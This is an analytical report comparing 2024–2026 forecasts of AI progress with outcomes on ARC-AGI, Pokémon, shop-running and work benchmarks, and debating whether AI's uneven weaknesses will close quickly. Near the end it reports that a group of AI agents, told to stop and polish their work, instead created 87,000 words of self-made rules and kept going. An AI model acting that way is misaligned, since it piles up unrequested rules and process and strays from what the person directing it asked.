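ARC-AGI has a longer record of predictions. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet podcast* describes a 2024 interview in which Dwarkesh Patel repeatedly asked Chollet why the best language model wouldn't master the first ARC-AGI test within a year. Chollet replied that only evidence could settle the question, but he doubted that scaling language models would be enough and thought existing methods had reached a plateau. By that December, the o3 preview had scored up to 87.5% on the test.

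Patel's suggested timing was therefore about right. Chollet's doubts are harder to judge, because o3 reasoned at length before answering and so was more than a scaled-up version of earlier models. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, language models without this kind of reasoning still did poorly on the first test in March 2026. Chollet was right that larger models alone wouldn't solve it, but within months a company already building language models had added the reasoning they lacked.

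When o3's scores came out, Chollet predicted that the model might score below 30% on the upcoming ARC-AGI-2 test. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports that the released version scored 3.0% at medium effort, and that at high effort it failed to respond or ran out of time on most puzzles. Chollet's scepticism was clearly right about o3, but Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% less than a year after the test was released.

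### What people expected of ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize designed its third test around the number of moves a player needs. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* expressed particular optimism about comparing people and AI this way. The organisation expected a model to need far more moves than a person even when it solved a game, but admitted this only in September, after Astra had used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The admission is credible because it is embarrassing and fits the scoring formula, which heavily penalises wasted moves. ARC Prize adds that systems relying on brute force still waste moves.

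The test still isn't quite beaten by the paper's definition, which requires human efficiency averaged over all the private games, including the half that commercial models are never tested on. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs had the best entry in the competition that ended in December, with a score of 72.56%.

ARC Prize launched its third test in March 2026 with headline scores of 100% for humans and less than 1% for AI. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, called exploration and forming a strategy a major bottleneck, even in Pokémon. But ARC Prize had already started on a fourth test and hoped to release one a year if progress justified it, so it evidently thought the third might not last long.

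Knoop also thought success on the third test would probably show when agents could work effectively in open-ended, unfamiliar settings. This looks premature, because Astra mastered the games in September but in October didn't meet Epoch AI's employee standard on any of the organisation's own tasks.

Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the project, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that, in his personal view, only "a completely new paradigm" would master the games. He doubted that success would come from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, or from a big AI company spending money and computing power. He thought an unknown developer might find the answer.

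Within about six months, OpenAI's Astra solved nearly all the games when it could keep its reasoning between moves, and models from Anthropic and Google soon followed. It is much more likely that the three companies improved their existing methods than that all three replaced them in half a year, though OpenAI has revealed little about how Astra works, so a new design can't be ruled out. An independent developer, Yi-Chia Chen, came first on the second test, with 91.25%, and second in the competition on the third, but only after the big companies' models had done better.

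The low scores in spring surprised even some people who expected the test to be hard. *Gap between human frontier models* had expected GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to do badly, but not to score under 0.5%.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about language models, published *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on the day the September results came out. He called Astra a genuine advance and saw its compact notes as vindication of his long campaign for AI that builds symbolic models of the world. He predicted "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks", and Epoch AI's results the next month fit this. But he gave no threshold or deadline, and almost any imperfect model would have fulfilled the prediction.

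### Few forecasts about shops

Few predictions about AI running shops are dated. Luna's forecast of a quick profit at Andon Market was wrong, and it is too early to judge the competing extrapolations of Vending-Bench 2 scores.

The forecasts closest to shop-keeping are two of Cotra's, which also involve suppliers, orders and a budget. She gave AI an 80% chance of being able to organise a birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of 2026, and a 20% chance of organising a wedding for 100. In August she said it was unclear whether AI could organise the party, because every component seemed within reach but she could find no documented case. She thought the wedding was still far off and expected poor reliability and judgment to be the main obstacles.

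### How typical these errors were

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Todd also scored his own forecasts, some of which he had made for a forecasting panel called LEAP.

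| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, contest programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
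| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open mathematics problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances that the leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. Events moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on output or employment yet.

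Todd scored the forecasts in October, which makes them look slower than they were. By then, a forecast for the end of 2026 could already have proved too low, but not too high. Cotra's August estimate that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected has the same weakness. She also warned that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

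Forecasts for the whole of 2025 look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close to the actual results. For FrontierMath, the median was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The biggest miss was on Cybench, a test of computer security skills, where models did 20 percentage points better than expected. Cotra, who took part in the same survey, overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. So the general underestimation Todd found is clearer for 2026 than for 2025.

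One of Todd's explanations also applies to ARC-AGI-3. He had not appreciated that, on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. From the launch until July, each new record on ARC-AGI-3 was roughly three to five times the previous one, although the clearer prompt may account for part of the first increase. A score below 1% was only three or four such steps from success, even though it looked like no progress.

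### Which side did better

| Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 | Verdict or Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet, 2024: o3 may score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% at medium effort | Right |
| Metaculus, 2025: 95.1% that Claude wins by the end of the year | It didn't | 0.90, too fast |
| Manifold, 2025: 41% that another model wins first | It did | 0.35 |
| Metaculus, 2026: Claude wins in May or June | May | Right |
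| Cotra: 80% for Pokémon at a ten-year-old's level | Achieved by June | 0.04 |
| Cotra: 80% for the birthday party | Unclear in August | 0.04 or 0.64 |
| Cotra: 20% for the wedding | Far off in August | 0.04 if it stays undone |
| ARC Prize: people will stay more efficient | Astra overtook the median person | Too slow |
| Donkers: only a new paradigm will master ARC-AGI-3 | Large companies' models did | Too slow |

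This sample has only nine forecasts. Three came from one person and three from people connected with ARC Prize, and one of the Metaculus medians came from only five people. Choosing a few different forecasts could reverse the balance between the two sides.

Among the sceptics, Chollet was right about what an existing model couldn't do, but ARC Prize and Donkers overestimated how long later models would have the same trouble. The early Metaculus forecasters correctly expected Claude to win eventually, but underestimated how long a single obstacle could hold up a long game.

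Neither side predicted the order in which the failures disappeared. *ARC-AGI-3* came closest by arguing that AI would first automate fields that models know well and in which they can check answers exactly. This fits the fast progress in mathematics and the slow progress in shops. But ARC Prize had designed its own games to be unfamiliar, and models mastered them within six months. Cotra gave AI a 20% chance of writing a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal in 2026. By August she thought AI had met that standard in spirit, though some people doubted that it could explain its results well enough. She had given the children's party an 80% chance, but nobody had yet documented a case.

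## Does fast closing show that the failures were transient?

People who expect AI to do whole jobs within a few years often reason from cases like these. They argue that the remaining failures will probably disappear because earlier failures at easy tasks did so within a year or so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued along these lines in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He recalled that critics had once doubted whether models could reason or grasp meaning, and he described such barriers as "dissolving within the big blob of compute", by which he means large amounts of computing power and varied data.

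The argument needs four premises:

1. Scores rose on the same task under comparable conditions.
2. The rise came from general ability, and not from added help, memorised answers or training aimed at the test.
3. The failures that closed are a fair sample of those that remain.
4. The abilities an AI needs to do a whole job by itself fail and improve in the same way.

Someone who is 80% sure of each of the four premises, and treats them as independent, should be only 41% sure that all four are true (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). But the conclusion could be right even if the argument fails. Helen Toner's October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, describes another way it could turn out to be right, in which AI gets good enough at AI research to fix its own weaknesses.

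### The same task under the same conditions

ARC-AGI-3 provides the best support for the first premise. The score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in less than two months with the same games, harness and prompt. The record on Vending-Bench 2 also tripled within a year under fixed rules, though not every developer's models kept improving.

Pokémon is the most famous case and a much weaker one, because Hershey kept changing the harness. The change log that Levine posted shows that for Opus 4.5, Hershey also updated the navigator to cross water and use the side entrances of gates. Earlier models could not benefit from these changes. However, Hershey also removed a lot of help, and Fable 5 later finished the remake from screenshots alone.

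That reply works for games but not for the real shops, where too much else changed along with the model. The first premise is therefore well supported for puzzles and the simulated business, likely true for Pokémon, and unproven for the real shops.

### General ability or practice

If models are becoming more capable in general, they should also improve at tasks nobody prepared them for. Robots may be the best example. *Project Fetch* by Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) describes an experiment from August 2025, in which Anthropic employees without robotics experience tried to make a robot dog perform tasks. The team that could ask Claude Opus 4.1 for help got more done, and faster, than the team that couldn't. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was controlling robots itself. According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* by Mowshowitz (2026), the model improved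 even on robotics tasks it had not been explicitly trained for. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most systems built specifically to control robots.

Outsiders can't check what Anthropic trained the model on, and the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out practice on similar tasks. Other results also show signs of such practice. A Gemini model used ARC-AGI's colour codes without being shown them, and Fable 5 did far better at the Pokémon game it remembered well than at another.

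Patel makes a broader objection, paraphrasing Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). AI companies pay for many custom practice environments that teach models to use Excel, Slack or a web browser. A system that learned as people do wouldn't need them. On this view, models seem to be gaining general ability only because they are being taught more and more separate skills.

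Amodei replied with a comparison to early language models. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of literary text, and it handled other kinds of writing poorly. GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the internet, generalised much better. He thinks practice environments will work the same way, and that a model trained on enough of them will be able to do tasks none of them covered. He admits that models need far more data than people, and calls this a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter.

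The two accounts differ on how much special practice each new skill takes. If Amodei is right, models should need less and less of it. Models from three companies soon mastered the unfamiliar private games in ARC-AGI-3, which gives his account some support. Opus 5 improved much less on the Witness puzzles, so they support it less. General ability therefore probably rose, but by less than the best-known scores suggest.

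The argument could still hold even if much of the improvement came from targeted practice. If developers could cheaply build practice tasks for every obstacle in a job, it would hardly matter to a forecaster whether the resulting skill was general. But such practice requires a way to grade answers, and puzzles are much easier to grade than most work.

### Which failures people notice

The third premise faces two selection effects that pull in opposite directions.

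The first makes progress look faster than it is. *The Shape of AI* (Mollick, 2025) borrows an idea from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems. Hughes noticed that progress often stalled on a single technical or social problem, which he called a reverse salient. Mollick thinks that AI companies concentrate on such problems, and that models improved rapidly at mathematics once it became an obvious barrier. A failure that is both important and famous attracts even more effort, so the time it takes to fix is a poor guide to how long an obscure one will last.

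The second makes progress look slower, because test-makers build new tests from whatever models still get wrong. Google kept only exam questions that at least one recent model had missed, and Epoch AI dropped chart-making from its work test once a model could do it. As long as test-makers can find any weakness, there will be a new test with low scores.

The two effects can push people's impressions far apart. Suppose, for example, that models have 100 weaknesses, 25 of them famous, and that in one year developers fix 20 of the famous ones and 15 of the others.

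| What somebody counts | Share fixed after one year |
|---|---|
| The 25 famous weaknesses | 80% |
| The 75 obscure weaknesses | 20% |
| All 100 weaknesses | 35% |
| A successor test built from the 65 that remain | 0% |

Someone who follows famous failures sees 80%, while someone who looks at the new test sees 0%. There's no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, because the first depends on which failures developers choose to fix and the second on how test-makers choose questions.

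Models also quickly overcame some less famous failures, which supports the premise. For example, they went from random guessing to passing the human baseline at drawing floor plans from photographs. But almost all the failures they overcame were on tasks that a program can score, such as floor plans, grid puzzles and bank balances, and many of the remaining failures are on tasks that a program can't score.

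Toner, of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives several reasons to expect the remaining failures to be harder to overcome. Some work has no quick test of success, such as a business strategy whose results take years to appear. Some depends on information that nobody has written down. For example, one of her colleagues manages grants through several clumsy university portals with partly outdated guidance, and has to know whom to phone when something doesn't work. Other work involves people who are trying to make the AI fail, as the journalists did with the newsroom kiosk. Some also requires hands-on experience, such as repairing equipment in a chemistry lab.

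Amodei answered a similar objection by saying that skills learned on checkable tasks already carry over to uncheckable ones. But he said his one fundamental long-run uncertainty was about uncheckable tasks, such as planning a Mars mission, discovering something like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel.

This premise has the weakest evidence of the four. A fair test would list many tasks in advance, including messy ones, and count every result. Cotra's predictions for 2026 came closest to this, but her list leaned towards tasks that are easy to specify.

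### From tests to whole jobs

Mowshowitz finds Fable 5.2 hardly better than Opus 5.5 for everyday purposes, but reports a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. The gain is the most direct support for the fourth premise, because a freelance project resembles a job much more than a puzzle does. Mollick (2026) wrote in *The Overhang* that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 could reliably do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed".

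That condition matters because an employee who needs constant guidance still takes up someone else's time. Mollick later asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects before bidding opens. It also read public agendas from 201 local governments to prepare the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. But he stopped the experiment before launch because he worried that the business would charge people for a poor service. He concluded that AI probably couldn't yet run a business consistently by itself.

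The strongest objection to the premise is that one weak component can block an entire job. *The Shape of AI* describes researchers who used GPT-4.1 to reproduce 12 Cochrane reviews, which are detailed summaries of medical evidence, in two days instead of the roughly 12 working years people would have needed. The system was more accurate than human reviewers, but it couldn't open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to handle them.

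This obstacle is probably gone, since agents now routinely open files and send emails. Some other obstacles are harder to see. In a personal note on the website of METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, a staff member described asking Claude Opus 4.6 to build text versions of two card games, *Slay the Spire* and *Balatro*. Both were mostly playable but somewhat broken. Four months later, the staff member examined one more closely and found further problems that an ordinary player might take a while to notice. In the writer's experience, models' work often looks good at first but worse on each inspection, whereas first impressions of a person's work are more reliable.

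If this is common, scores that miss such faults will overstate progress, and developers can't train away faults that nobody has found. Mowshowitz's comparison fits this worry, since Opus 5.5 remained slightly ahead of Fable 5.2 on two tests where a judge evaluates the finished work, although Fable 5.2 was the stronger model overall.

Against this, Amodei pointed to programming, which he considers the closest AI has come to mastering a whole job. A new employee may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model can read it into its context window immediately. Patel replied that code is a special case because it is a written record of the project, and few other jobs have such a record. Both points seem right. Organisations could write down much more of what their employees know, which would help AI with other jobs too, but that depends on the organisations rather than on the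 next model.

Fable 5.2 also closed about half of the gap that its predecessor had left on Epoch AI's work tasks. Job-level abilities are therefore improving, and for some models quickly. Nobody has measured both job-level abilities and puzzle-solving for long enough to know whether they improve at the same rate.

### The wait for the last failure

Even if every failure closes quickly, it may take a long time for all of them to close. Suppose that a particular failure has a half-life of 12 months, meaning that at any time it has a 50% chance of closing within the next year. The average wait is then

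12 / ln 2 ≈ 17.3 months

which is longer than the half-life because a few failures last for many years.

Now suppose that an AI can do a certain job only after 20 such failures have closed, and that they close independently. At the start, any of the 20 could be the first to close, so the first success comes after an average of only 17.3 / 20 months. The next takes 17.3 / 19 months, and so on, until a single failure remains and takes 17.3 months by itself. The total is

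17.3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) ≈ 62 months

or just over five years. Ten of the failures close in about the first year, and the other ten take more than four years. In such a world, an observer would see half the obstacles vanish in a year and might easily expect the job to be automated within another.

The long wait depends heavily on the failures being independent. A general improvement, such as better memory, might close many at once. If the 20 failures fell into four groups of five, and the failures in each group closed together, the average wait would be 17.3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ≈ 36 months.

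Alternatively, half of each failure's monthly chance of closing might come from a single advance that would fix every failure, and half from work on that failure alone. The single advance would take 34.6 months on average. Separate fixes would occasionally close the whole list sooner, so the average time to close it would be about 33 months.

| How the 20 failures close | Average wait for all of them |
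|---|---|
| Independently | 62 months |
| In four groups of five | 36 months |
| Half through one shared advance, half separately | 33 months |
| All together | 17 months |

The evidence in the earlier sections mainly concerns whether the failures were independent, and it suggests that they were only partly so. Some causes are clearly shared. Letting GPT-6 Astra keep its reasoning between moves fixed almost all its remaining failures in ARC Prize's games, and poor memory was also a problem in Pokémon and the café. *The Shape of AI* gives a similar example from late 2025, when better image generation suddenly improved AI's slides and other visual documents.

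Other failures evidently have separate causes. Fable 5.2 did almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 but fell behind an older Claude model in the simulated vending business. GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's combined index but not on the work tasks. If models overcame all their failures together, a model that led on one test would rarely trail so far on another.

There is much less evidence about the other assumptions. The figure of 20 serious obstacles is invented, and a real job might involve five or 200. A half-life of 12 months is plausible for the failures that have closed, but an estimate based only on those is too short because it leaves out every failure that is still open.

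The failures may also have very different half-lives. One with a half-life of five years would take 87 months to fix on average, however quickly the other 19 were fixed. The forecast then depends almost entirely on whether such a failure exists. The model also describes the wait until AI can do the job alone. If people make up for its last few weaknesses, AI can change the job much earlier.

### Engineering gaps, a missing ability or lasting unevenness

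Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, suggests that people disagree partly because some judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst. Jaggedness is a common name for AI's uneven strengths and weaknesses. The three main positions also lead to different predictions, so evidence could count against each.

**Engineering gaps.** Amodei thinks more training of the existing kind may be enough. He considers longer context windows an engineering problem that developers can solve by training models on longer inputs and fitting the extra data into the chips' memory. He thinks continual learning, or learning permanently from experience, may be unnecessary, and he saw a good chance that it would be solved within a year or two anyway. He was 90% confident that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years, and about 50% confident that it would exist within one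 to three.

*The Shape of AI* discusses a diagram by Tomas Pueyo, who offers another reason not to worry about weaknesses. He argues that human ability is roughly fixed while AI's keeps growing, so an AI that is relatively bad at running a vending machine may still become better at it than any person.

Amodei has a commercial interest in this view, but he has also made a prediction that can be checked. Patel asked when an AI that had worked with him for six months would be as good as a human video editor with the same experience, and Amodei guessed one to three years. If no such AI exists by early 2029, despite much longer context windows, that would count against his view. It would count against Pueyo's if AI stayed below human level at even one ability that many jobs need through several more generations of models.

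Patel has tried for years to give models simple writing and editing tasks. When he asks one to find the best clips in a transcript, it does about a seven-out-of-ten job, but he can't coach it to improve over time as he could an employee. He thinks this lack of continual, on-the-job learning would keep him from handing over the whole job even if models could use a computer perfectly. He said companies would probably solve the problem within years, but he expects that people would then discover another missing piece of human intelligence.

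The first part of this view is easy to test. It would be wrong if a model got steadily better at an unfamiliar job over several months without special training, or if companies automated many whole jobs with models that don't learn this way. The claim that more pieces will turn out to be missing is much harder to refute because, as with a series of successor tests, somebody can always identify a new gap after the last one closes. Patel could make this claim testable by naming the next gap before continual learning arrives.

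Toner expects AI to keep improving and to keep failing in important ways, at least for some time. She stresses that AI could still eventually surpass people at almost everything, and cause great disruption before then. The order in which abilities arrive matters to her because it affects who gains power and who has time to adapt.

In November 2026, Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, or "Jagged AGI". He was using AGI to mean AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, which leaves out physical work and dealing with people. He thinks the remaining gaps are mainly in taste and judgment. When he asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a demanding literature course by the poet W. H. Auden, its first version was accurate but joyless, and its second was a children's game with bells. It fixed each problem in minutes, but had to be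 told about every one.

凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese account of Mollick's tests, reports that Fable 5.2 directed a group of agents that built 328 virtual 3D worlds in two days. The quality varied and the teams kept choosing the same subjects, so Mollick told them to stop building and polish what they had. Several days later he found that they had created a bureaucracy to do the polishing, with 87,000 words of rules. The agents could make a lot of progress on a complicated job but didn't stop when they should have, a fault that none of the game scores would have revealed.

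Mollick ended his post by wondering "a bit anxiously" how long this phase would last, so he doesn't treat the unevenness as permanent. But Willison (2025) quotes him using "Jagged AGI" in April 2025 for o3 and Gemini 2.5, when reasoning models were scoring in single digits on ARC-AGI-2. Because the term fits both those models and Fable 5.2, it isn't much use for judging the speed of progress. Mollick's more specific claim about Fable 5.2 would be wrong if experts in many fields examined its work closely and rejected most of it. The expectation of lasting unevenness would be wrong if models' taste, judgment and resistance to trickery caught up with their mathematics within a few generations.

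A measure of unevenness would help to settle this, and *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. A model's score on each task is the number of standard deviations it is above or below the human average, with extreme values capped. The standard deviation of these scores is the model's jaggedness index. With only two tasks, the index is half the difference between the scores.

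| Model | Contest mathematics | ARC-AGI-1 | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Unevenness fell by about 40% between two models released eight months apart. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, present this only as an illustration, and elsewhere in the paper they call jaggedness a structural property of current designs and ways of scaling them up. The two tests also have maximum scores. A model with perfect marks on both would be 2.50 and 1.57 standard deviations above the human averages, giving an index of

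(2.50 − 1.57) / 2 ≈ 0.47

regardless of how badly it did at everything else. To distinguish the three positions, the index would need dozens of tasks fixed in advance, including ones without an obvious maximum, such as running a shop for a year or learning a new job from a colleague.
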